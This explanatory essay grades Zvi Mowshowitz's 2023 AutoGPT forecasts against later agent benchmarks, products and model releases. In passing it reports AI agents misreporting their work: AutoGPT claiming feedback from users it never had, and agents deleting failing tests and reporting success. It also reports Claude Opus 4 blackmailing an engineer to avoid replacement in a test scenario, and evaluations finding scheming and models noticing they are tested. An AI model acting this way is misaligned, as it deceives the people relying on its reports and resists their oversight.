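# Zvi Mowshowitz's "On AutoGPT" (April 2023) and how its forecasts about AI agents held up

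## What the April 2023 post said about AutoGPT

AutoGPT is an open-source program that the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023. It ran GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had launched about two weeks earlier, in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted the model for the next step and carried it out. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps like this, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser. The ordinary code around the model (the loop, memory, tools and prompts) is called the scaffold. AutoGPT was a scaffold that made GPT-4, which on its own answered a prompt and stopped, act as an agent. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on April 21, less than a month after launch, which put it ahead of the programming language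 Go.

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers AI weekly. He considers advanced AI a threat to human survival and is also a keen user of current AI tools. On April 13, 2023, he published *On AutoGPT* in the newsletter and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, where he posts as Zvi. In the post, he asks what AutoGPT had achieved so far and whether people should welcome such programs, and he closes with 24 forecasts.

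The post came out in the middle of a craze for AI agents. The next day, the Ars Technica article *Hype grows over "autonomous" AI agents that loop GPT-4 outputs* (2023) described a loose group of developers writing scripts that let GPT-4 attempt multistep tasks with as little human help as possible. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, a similar program by Yohei Nakajima, had drawn most of the attention. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) covered the same excitement in Fortune a day later.

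Zvi at first confused the two programs, believing that a venture capitalist with no coding background had made AutoGPT in a few days. That was Nakajima, who made BabyAGI (the post calls it "BabyGPT"). He had the idea, and GPT-4 wrote the code and the accompanying paper. A LessWrong reader pointed out the error, and the post now includes the correction. The error matters a little for the larger argument because Richards, who made AutoGPT, knew how to program, so the claim that a non-programmer could turn GPT-4 into an agent holds only for BabyAGI.

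### How the program worked

The user starts by giving the agent a name, a role, and up to five goals, which the scaffold puts into a prompt. An investor at Sequoia Capital who spent an afternoon reading the code of several agents found AutoGPT's core loop fairly simple: each agent has that initial prompt, a set of actions it can execute, a message history, and a workspace for files.

The model's answer has fixed headings for its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan (a short list of tasks), a criticism of the plan, and finally one command with its arguments, such as a Google search for a given phrase. The command is only text until the scaffold extracts it and, if the user approves, runs it.

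The scaffold stores the result in memory outside the model, because GPT-4 retains nothing between calls. Prompt length is limited, so the scaffold feeds back only the relevant part of what it has stored. On the next turn, the model receives the goals again with the new result. It writes a new plan that drops finished tasks and moves up or adds others, then outputs the next command. The loop continues until the model marks the job as done or the user stops it.

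Zvi describes AutoGPT as a queue in which the program generates tasks, ranks them, executes the first, and adds new ones based on the result. That description fits BabyAGI better, since BabyAGI kept an explicit task list and used a separate prompt to reorder it. AutoGPT's "queue" was just the plan that the model rewrote on every turn.

Corin's *Auto-GPT* (2023), published on April 23, shows the loop in a log of his third attempt to get useful results from the program. He gave it goals about managing an investment portfolio. On the first turn, the model wrote that it needed information on the state of the financial market, planned to search for information and then analyze it, included a warning against relying on a single source, and issued a search for "current state of the financial market". Corin let it run, and it went on to analyze the results, search for the best-performing stocks and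 funds, and download an article from Forbes.

It got stuck there, trying to download the same article again and again, even after Corin suggested looking for mutual funds instead. He restarted with the same goals, and this time the model produced a sensible five-item plan, from analyzing the portfolio to executing trades, followed by the command "do_nothing". When he asked for some stocks worth buying, it returned the same plan and "do_nothing" again. This is probably partly due to the design. A command that does nothing returns no new information, so the next prompt is almost identical to the last one and tends to produce a similar answer.

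Easier goals did not help much. When asked to plan a dinner party, AutoGPT found an article with recipes, tried to determine which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance, and got stuck because the article didn't include that information. Corin finally asked for one simple, healthy recipe. After visiting the same page several times, the program recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a broken link.

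### The assessment

Zvi asked in a heading what AutoGPT had actually accomplished, and answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He softened this almost at once. Some users said that AutoGPT was good at market research, and faster at it than the usual GPT-4 or Bing interfaces (Bing's chatbot also ran on GPT-4). There were vaguer claims, such as that it could hold complex conversations with customers, but nobody making them said they were actually using it that way. AutoGPT also had the familiar problems of getting distracted or confused, going round in loops, and leaving work half-finished. Its successes were mostly things that GPT-4 or Bing could do anyway, though AutoGPT perhaps saved the user some prompting.

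AutoGPT was two weeks old when Zvi made this assessment. He did not yet have the kind of GPT-4 access it needed, and the post describes no run of his own. He relied on what other people posted, and even more on the lack of bragging about results, which he found striking, though he conceded that most users would rather use a tool than write about it.

Still, the hands-on accounts from that spring fit his description closely. Corin's runs looped and left work unfinished. In a worse case, AutoGPT was writing a Windows tutorial for a tester at the technology site Tom's Hardware when it proposed trying the draft on a sample group of users. The tester, curious how it would find any, gave permission. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though it had no users to ask and the text had barely changed. But within days, a user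 named Varun Mayya also reported a small multistep success, in which AutoGPT detected that it lacked a piece of software called Node, looked up how to install it, followed a link from a programming forum, and got a server running.

Despite these problems, Zvi expected agents to get better memory, focus, plug-ins, prompts and ways of ranking tasks, even without any advance in the underlying models. He thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in capability, and he called the looping easy enough to fix. He wrote that the agents available in April would look poor within two weeks, let alone two years.

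Mowshowitz expected jumps rather than gradual improvement because of how AutoGPT divides up work. It splits a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until it reaches something it can do directly. Once it can reliably complete subtasks of a certain size, it can treat each as a single step, combine them into something larger, and repeat the process. Simple arithmetic supports this idea. An agent that must get ten steps right in a row finishes about 35 percent of the time if it has a 90 percent chance at each step, and about 90 percent of the time if it has a 99 percent chance. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them, neither of which is quite true. A modest improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden change in what the whole system can do.

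The weak point is whether a scaffold can provide that reliability. Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, argued that month that AutoGPT's problems were inherent to GPT-4 and that no better scaffold would fix them. Zvi thought it was far too early to say, because people had tried only quite basic things. The post allows for both views. Zvi wrote that tinkering would soon show which tasks were hard for the model and which only needed the right scaffold, and that he was highly uncertain how far the approach could go.

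Much of the rest of the post is about safety and the nature of agents. Mowshowitz argues that building weak agents early avoids an "agent overhang", in which the first agents would arrive suddenly and already be powerful. He mentions ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity. He also disputes the writer Sarah Constantin's view that programs like AutoGPT are not true agents, and discusses a simulated town of language-model characters from researchers at Stanford and Google.

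### The 24 forecasts

The closing list mixes forecasts about products, accidents, safety testing and games. In short form, and in the post's order, Zvi predicted that:

1. In the short term AutoGPT and its kind will stay severely limited and overhyped, with no string of major incidents or major accomplishments.
2. Useful applications will still appear fairly soon, in bounded tasks with clear subtasks that people would otherwise work through by hand.
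3. For a while the best agents will be narrower and less autonomous, will rely on a known pool of tricks, and will often know when to ask a person for help.
4. Microsoft's Copilot for its office software, and perhaps Google's equivalent, will overshadow agents for a time, as most people stick with tools known to be safe.
5. Those products will absorb agent logic behind the scenes, in a sandbox, and for a good while will keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves or checks what the agent does.
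6. In the longer run agents with proper scaffolds and restrictions will prove the right way to automate medium-complexity tasks and customer service, with risk management a major focus.
7. Services will help people create more dependable agents, mostly through conversation with an agent.
8. Chatbots will commonly respond to a request by starting an agent, or by offering to.
9. A growing class of actions will come to feel like single steps that one can simply ask for and expect to go well.
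10. A divide will grow between areas where trust, regulation and liability permit such systems and areas where they do not, and ways to "let things be messy" will be a major source of disruption.
11. After a slow start, economic pressure will build to deploy more agents and give them more authority.
12. Pressure will also build to take agents "off the leash", so that they put their goals ahead of morality or harm to others.
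13. A popular kind of agent will assign tasks to its user, and many people will let agents plan their days.
14. Prompt injection (text in a web page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction) will be a major problem, and careless users will probably regret giving agents free internet or email access.
15. Some people will use agents very foolishly and lose ever larger sums of money, and some of these cases will become public.
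16. The incidents will probably include at least one widely used system that nobody should have deployed that way.
17. Agents will work much better on the next generation of models, and GPT-5 versions will be much more robust and a lot scarier.
18. The evaluator ARC Evals, now called METR, will have no trivial job when it tests models worthy of the name GPT-5.
19. Most likely, such tests will turn up things that everyone would once have considered grounds not to release a model, and the developers will add "safeguards", move the goalposts and release it anyway.
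20. By the end of 2023 people will have set agents loose on the internet with no means for humans to control them or shut them down, and will be in denial about the implications.
21. Online game worlds full of language-model agents will appear within a few months, a popular and fun one within the year, and many more in 2024.
22. Some of these worlds will provide good data on power-seeking and show that an agent can take over a virtual world under suitable conditions, though many people will dismiss the result.
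23. Versions of these worlds will become the best-known use of virtual reality, which will grow greatly in popularity as a result.
24. All of this will look silly and wrong, and he will change his mind on a lot of it, likely by the end of May 2023.

Only forecasts 20, 21 and 24 come with dates. Zvi apologized for this, saying he found it very hard to know whether to think in weeks, months or years. Outside the list, he loosely guessed that economically important effects would begin roughly when agents had good access to a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to come. He gave no numerical probabilities, only occasional words like "likely" and "high probability", so readers can't check his calibration as they could with a list of percentages. His stated purpose was to be concrete, share intuitions, and find out which parts sounded like nonsense once people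 had thought about them.

Forecast 24 is partly about the other 23 forecasts and partly about Zvi himself. He does not appear to have graded the list, in May 2023 or later. The closest he came was a passing remark in *On Devin*, a March 18, 2024 post about Cognition's coding agent. He wrote that agents were working better on the current generation of models than "we anticipated" and would get much better with GPT-5. He was revising his expectations about how quickly agents would improve, but he did not withdraw any particular forecast.

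LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they picked it out for wider attention. The curator gave three reasons: the idea of an agent overhang was fairly useful, the post helped in thinking about the upper limits of current models, and Mowshowitz made concrete predictions while admitting that they might soon feel out of date. The post also prompted another reader to write a "kill switch" for AutoGPT and submit it to the project.

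Each forecast is graded as right, partly right, wrong, or too vague to grade, based on events through the end of 2025. "Partly right" means that the forecast bundled several claims and only some came true. "Too vague" means that no plausible course of events could have contradicted it. An undated forecast counts as right if the thing it describes had happened by the cut-off. Where Zvi wrote "for a while", it is enough that such a period occurred, and "the short term" in forecast 1 means the rest of 2023. For dated forecasts, a missed date and a missed event are separate failures, so an event that arrived a year late still counts as having happened. Where events in 2026 would change a verdict, a note describes the change, but the end-of-2025 verdict stands.

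## What controlled tests of agents found

Seven months after Zvi's post, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tried AutoGPT on 466 questions written to test AI assistants. AutoGPT did badly. Most of the paper's six authors worked at Meta or at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one worked at AutoGPT.

The questions are easy for people but tedious. For one, a person has to find a 2018 clinical trial on acne patients on a US government website and look up how many people enrolled (90). Every question has a single short answer, so a program can mark it. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps and at most one tool, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

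| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All 466 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

The last column weights each level by its number of questions. By that measure, the loop, memory and web access together helped GPT-4 answer about two more questions out of 466. AutoGPT did better than plain GPT-4 at Level 1, the easiest, but it solved only one of the 245 questions at Level 2, where plain GPT-4 averaged about six. (Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT disappointing even at Level 1 compared with plain GPT-4, but their own figures contradict this.) AutoGPT also took slightly longer than the human annotators at both levels, needing nearly eight minutes for a typical Level 1 question and nearly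 twelve for a Level 2 question.

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read files or run calculations, and the researchers chose which ones to switch on for each question. GPT-4 with these plugins scored about three times as high as AutoGPT, which used the same model but chose its own tools. So GPT-4 could make some use of tools, but it was poor at running the whole process by itself. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 partly caused AutoGPT's low score, and they wanted a new evaluation soon.

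Forecast 1, that AutoGPT and similar agents would stay severely limited and overhyped in the short term, was right. No string of major accomplishments or incidents followed in 2023. But the post also expected, more optimistically, that April's agents would look poor within two weeks, and the GAIA results count against this. After seven months of work by one of the most popular open-source projects in the world, AutoGPT scored barely higher than the model it ran on.

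### Scaffolds or models

Agents improved greatly in the next two years, and it matters for judging the post whether the scaffolds or the models were responsible. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers nine main models on nine benchmarks under several scaffolds, with 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On one benchmark, GAIA, it tests nine model configurations with each of two scaffolds: Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, built for web research, and the team's own general-purpose scaffold.

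| Model | Open Deep Research | General-purpose scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.8% | 64.2% | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 56.4% | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13.3 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9% | 58.2% | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 36.4% | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9% | 30.3% | 5.4 |
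| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.8% | 54.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0.6 |

The median gap between a model's scores under the two scaffolds was about ten points. For two of the Claude configurations, the gap was more than 27 points, but each did better with a different scaffold. GPT-4.1 was the least typical case, with scores only one question apart. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Under Open Deep Research, scores ranged from 19.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8 percent for GPT-5.

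Every score in the table is higher than the 14.6 percent that GPT-4 scored with hand-picked plugins, but the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Kapoor and colleagues used only the 165 questions whose answers are public, whereas the 2023 scores cover all 466. Newer models may have seen the public answers in training, and an agent with a browser can look them up. On another benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, though in some cases the agent did not use it. They also ran most configurations only once. A score near 50 percent on 165 questions has a standard error of about four points, so the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance.

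A later episode shows how badly a poor scaffold can understate a model's ability. CORE-Bench Hard is a benchmark in which an agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and must install what it needs, run the code and report the results. In November 2025 the leaderboard team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it. The model scored 42 percent with a scaffold made for the benchmark and 33 percent with the general-purpose one, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the model, then ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. There it scored 78 percent, at about half the cost of the 42 percent run, according to the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*. The team checked his results, corrected a few grading errors by hand and retired the benchmark as solved, as Kapoor (2025) announced in *CORE-Bench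 is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

Claude Code did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1, released only a few months earlier, scored 42 percent with it and 51 percent with the older scaffold, so the gain came from the combination of model and scaffold, not from the scaffold alone. One plausible reason is that Anthropic develops its models and Claude Code together, so a newer model is better suited to the tools Claude Code provides.

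### Training models to act

In the post, Zvi expected progress from better scaffolds and from the next generation of language models to put inside them. He did not anticipate that developers would train models directly on agent tasks. He did wonder whether a model might accidentally start to behave like an agent during training, but the people he described making agents on purpose were wrapping code around a finished model.

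The method is reinforcement learning. A developer gives the model a task and some tools, such as software with a failing test, and lets it make many attempts. A program checks which attempts succeeded, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in those attempts more likely. AutoGPT's prompt told GPT-4 to write a plan and a criticism of it on every turn, but GPT-4 could do this without changing its behavior much. Practice on thousands of tasks teaches a model which plans and corrections lead to a finished job.

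In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time such models appeared. Most of those measures cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

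Judging by the leaderboard's logs, agents still make plenty of errors, but many can now recover from them, unlike the AutoGPT run that kept downloading the same Forbes article. On CORE-Bench, about 84 percent of successful runs included at least one failed use of a tool. Runs in which an agent failed to find a file and then found it with a revised search succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for other runs. This is a correlation, and stronger models may both recover more and succeed more.

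### Time horizons from GPT-4 to 2026

The evaluator METR has a measure that covers the whole period. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR put GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes. It ran the model in its own scaffold, which was more careful than AutoGPT, and on tasks suited to it, but GPT-4 still failed at most things that take a person much longer than a few minutes. Jim Fan's view in April 2023 that AutoGPT's problems were inherent to GPT-4 therefore looks mostly correct.

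Models barely improved over the next year. On METR's revised set of tasks, GPT-4, its November 2023 update and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, all have horizons of about four minutes. That same month, Zvi wrote about Cognition's Devin, which had solved almost 14 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. He called Devin a quantum leap over earlier attempts at complex multistep work. But he assumed that the demonstrations were cherry-picked, would not have dared to run Devin on his own computer, and agreed that automating software engineering was at least three to five years away.

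Mowshowitz's remark that agents were working better than expected on current models is more interesting when compared with METR's figures. If the models had hardly improved, most of Devin's advance probably came from the engineering around them, as the 2023 post had predicted. This is an inference, because Cognition kept its methods secret.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times GPT-4's on the same set of tasks. The length of task that the models complete 80 percent of the time grew by about as much, from about one minute for GPT-4 to about 25 minutes for GPT-5.

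There were soon too few long tasks to measure the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 and a half hours on the new set, but only about one hour at 80 percent reliability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

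These time horizons are more reliable for comparing models than as absolute figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never shifted by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon could then be anywhere from one hour to five. The same error would move GPT-4's horizon the same way, however, so it would hardly affect the comparison between the two.

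A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A horizon of 14 and a half hours therefore does not mean an employer can give an agent nearly two days of ordinary work and expect it to finish.

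None of this makes GPT-4 a good agent, so forecast 17, that agents would work much better on the next generation of models and that GPT-5 versions would be much more robust, was right. Whether they are also "a lot scarier" is harder to test. As a reasonable proxy, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which brings extra safeguards. It had not classified any GPT-4 model that way. GPT-5 agents still made mistakes, though. In simulated airline bookings, Kapoor and colleagues found one using the wrong payment method, even though the scaffold's prompt accidentally included examples from the test.

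### Constantin's objection

These results are also relevant to a disagreement in the post. Sarah Constantin's *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023) argued that agents like AutoGPT were not the kind that could threaten humanity. She accepted that a powerful, goal-driven AI would be extremely dangerous and probably impossible to stop. But she did not expect one in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s, because it would need abilities that nobody was close to building.

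One of these is a causal model of the world. Constantin wrote that an agent must reason about the consequences of its actions by asking what would happen if it acted differently. A system that has only learned which words tend to follow which may describe a plan without being able to do this. Another is what she called goal robustness across ontologies. An agent's ontology is its basic way of dividing the world into things, and a robust goal survives a change in it. Someone who wants to protect their family still wants to after learning that people are made of atoms, even though the original goal didn't involve atoms. An AI that lost its goal whenever its picture of the world changed could not pursue anything for long.

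Zvi agreed that AutoGPT lacked stable goals and called this a key and perhaps fatal weakness. But he thought that years of tinkering with scaffolds would make agents' goals about as stable as people's. He could not see how a system could have a working model of the world without causality, so he expected causality to come with better world models. He was most confident in rejecting Constantin's claim that the financial incentive to solve these problems was weak.

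Zvi was clearly right about the incentive, given how much money has since gone into agents. The long-task results are less conclusive on the technical points than they might seem. An agent that works for hours on a piece of software has to keep track of its goal, notice when a change hasn't worked, and try another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models cannot hold a goal or reason about consequences in any useful sense. But this ability came partly from training, not only from the scaffolds Zvi was counting on.

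But METR's tasks state the goal at the start, and nothing that happens later changes what it means, so they don't test goal robustness in Constantin's sense. A better test would overturn the agent's understanding of the situation halfway through and check whether it still pursued what the user wanted. Success on METR's tasks also doesn't show how an agent reasons. Constantin distinguished between running through familiar scripts, as people do for much of the day, and stopping to model a new situation. Heavy training on software tasks might give an agent a very large stock of scripts, so it could succeed without modeling new situations.

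METR's 2026 update included some tasks that call for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Constantin's picture, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that reinforcement learning needs a quick way to check success, which these tasks lack. Her forecast runs to the end of the 2030s, so it is still open.

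### Worrying results and release decisions

Forecasts 18 and 19 concern the testing of models before release. Forecast 18, that evaluating a model worthy of the name GPT-5 would not be a trivial job for METR, was right, although it was an easy forecast to satisfy. METR examined whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and evading control, or by sabotaging its developer, and concluded that this was unlikely. Test scores alone could not support that conclusion, so METR also studied the model's written reasoning, some of which showed GPT-5 working out that it was being tested, and relied on information from OpenAI about how the model had been trained.

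In forecast 19, Mowshowitz predicted more specifically that developers would respond to alarming results with "safeguards" and moved goalposts, and release the model anyway. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 comes close to matching this. According to Anthropic's system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further before launch. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It added stronger safeguards and released the model.

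OpenAI's ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, also with additional safeguards. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both loosened their rules shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. About a week before Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It isn't clear that either release depended on these changes. OpenAI's rules already allowed it to release a highly capable model with sufficient safeguards, and it did not use the new option for ChatGPT agent.

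Forecast 19 was partly right. The safeguards, the looser rules and the releases all happened. The claim that everyone would once have agreed not to release such models is weaker, because both companies had said in advance that dangerous capabilities would require safeguards, not necessarily withholding a model. Mowshowitz expected the most alarming findings to come from METR, but those about Claude Opus 4 came from Apollo Research and Anthropic itself.

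In 2026 developers twice held a model back. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, then in June released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. That is close to the sequence Zvi described. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, however, is a counterexample. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company dropped the model's planned October release after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

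## How agents were used in products

In December 2024, Cognition put Devin, the coding agent whose demonstrations Zvi suspected of being cherry-picked, on general sale for $500 a month. There were few detailed accounts of people using it for ordinary work until Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, which describes how it did on 20 tasks from their team at Answer.AI, a small AI research company. The user sends Devin a request in the workplace chat program Slack, and Devin works on its own computer, with a browser, a code editor and a command line.

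### Bounded tasks

Three of the 20 tasks succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive. Sorting them by type shows where Devin was weakest.

| Type of task | Success | Inconclusive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyzing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did well on its first task, copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both, guided the user through Google's settings, and finished in about an hour, needing only a few minutes of the user's time. Forecast 2 describes this kind of job, with clear subtasks that someone would otherwise work through by hand. Collecting an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar is the same kind of job, but Devin got stuck trying to parse the web page, much as AutoGPT had got stuck on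 its Forbes article. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed.

The choice of tasks probably made Devin look somewhat worse than it was. Three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual programming system that Answer.AI develops and that Devin had probably seen little of in training. But Devin had the documentation, and Husain had less trouble with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the AI in small steps. Whitaker thought the tasks Devin could do were so small that he could do them faster himself, and that Devin would probably fail at anything larger.

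The benefit was hard to judge even when the programmer was in charge. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who mostly used Cursor. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This is a good reason to distrust users' own estimates, and to doubt that a tool must be helping because people use it a lot. METR later thought developers were probably faster with the tools of early 2026, but by then so many refused to work without AI that a fair comparison was difficult.

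Coding agents improved a lot at the end of 2025. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from early 2026, a programmer who had given up coding three years earlier describes building software with Claude Code without looking at the code. The programmer thinks this was not possible before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The programmer spent half an hour writing one set of instructions, which saved at least a day of work.

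Forecast 2, that useful applications would appear fairly soon in bounded tasks, was right, although "fairly soon" turned out to mean about two years.

Forecast 3 was partly right. For a while the most successful agents were narrower and less autonomous than AutoGPT, and programmers supervised them closely. But Zvi also expected many agents to know when to ask a person for help, and they were poor at this. Devin spent more than a day attempting a setup that the hosting service Railway does not support, and made up features along the way. Claude Code stops for permission, but often because of the type of action it is about to take rather than because it has recognized a problem. According to Second Thoughts, an agent that has to make all of a program's tests pass may delete the ones it can't fix, mention this in passing, and report success.

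Results were more mixed in customer service, which appears in forecast 6 alongside tasks of medium complexity. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. By contrast, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

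At the end of 2025, forecast 6 was therefore partly right. Agents had become a good way to automate some programming, and risk management was a growing business, but it was not clear that agents were the right way to run customer service. The evidence for the forecast is stronger in 2026. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, and that customers' use of its paid customer-service credits had quadrupled in three months. Neither figure measures quality, because an agent may be "involved" in a change that a person rewrites, and a company pays for credits whether or not its customers get their problems solved.

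Forecast 10 was also partly right. A wide gap opened between areas where people relied on agents and areas where they did not, but regulation and liability explain only some of it. Programmers can run code to see if it works and undo it if it doesn't, while a wrong hotel booking or tax form is harder to catch and reverse. "Letting things be messy" describes the new style of programming well. The programmer in Second Thoughts sometimes has the agent build several versions of a program instead of deciding which approach is best.

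### Office assistants and standalone agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. Microsoft began selling it to large companies in November 2023 for $30 per user per month. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot gained over 160 percent more paid seats in the last quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, and the total reached 15 million. That was about 3 percent of the more than 450 million business seats for Microsoft 365.

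A paid seat is also not the same as a user. Digital Trends cites surveys in which only 20 to 30 percent of people with a Copilot license used it in a given week, though the origin of this figure is unclear. Microsoft itself reported that daily users had grown tenfold in a year, without giving a number. A survey of more than 150,000 American AI subscribers by Recon Analytics suggests that many workers used Copilot for lack of an alternative. Moneywise reports that 68 percent used it when their employer offered nothing else, 18 percent when they also had ChatGPT, and 8 percent when they had Google's Gemini as well. (Moneywise infers that nine in ten of Microsoft's 450 million users choose a competitor. This does not follow, because the 8 percent applies only to workers with all three.)

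Copilot nevertheless earned more than the leading agents for some time. At full price, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, or about $3.2 billion if every customer had a 40 percent discount. Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, having more than doubled since the start of the year, so it was probably no more than about $1.25 billion at the end of 2025.

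Within months, the coding agent Claude Code appears to have overtaken Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, in revenue. By July 2026 Copilot had 30 million seats, worth at most $10.8 billion a year, and many customers were getting 20 to 40 percent off (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) put Claude Code's annual run-rate at more than $14 billion in June, though that figure is unofficial. By October Microsoft 365 had grown to 470 million paid seats, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026), but Microsoft gave no new seat count for Copilot. It said instead that Copilot's daily users had increased more than fivefold in a year, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

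Forecast 4 was partly right. Copilot overshadowed agents for a time, at least in sales. But most people did not settle on Microsoft's or Google's assistant as the safe choice, since relatively few paid for Copilot and ChatGPT was far more popular. Gemini's sales are hard to measure because Google began including it in its standard business subscriptions in January 2025, which leaves no separate sales figure.

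Forecast 5, that these products would absorb agent logic, was right. In 2025 Microsoft added a research agent and an Agent Mode that carries out multistep work inside a document or spreadsheet, where the user can see and correct the result. The period of close human supervision that Zvi expected lasted until 2026. That summer Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, which completes multistep tasks across a user's work data, and introduced "Autopilots", which run for long periods on their own.

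### Delegating to agents

One of the Autopilots is an always-on personal assistant built on OpenClaw, the nearest thing AutoGPT has to a successor. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through ordinary messaging apps, and can use the user's files, email and accounts. It caught on in January 2026 and, like AutoGPT, became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks. Unlike AutoGPT, it ran on models that could finish a useful share of what people asked for, and by the summer Microsoft, which is cautious about its business customers, was selling a version of it.

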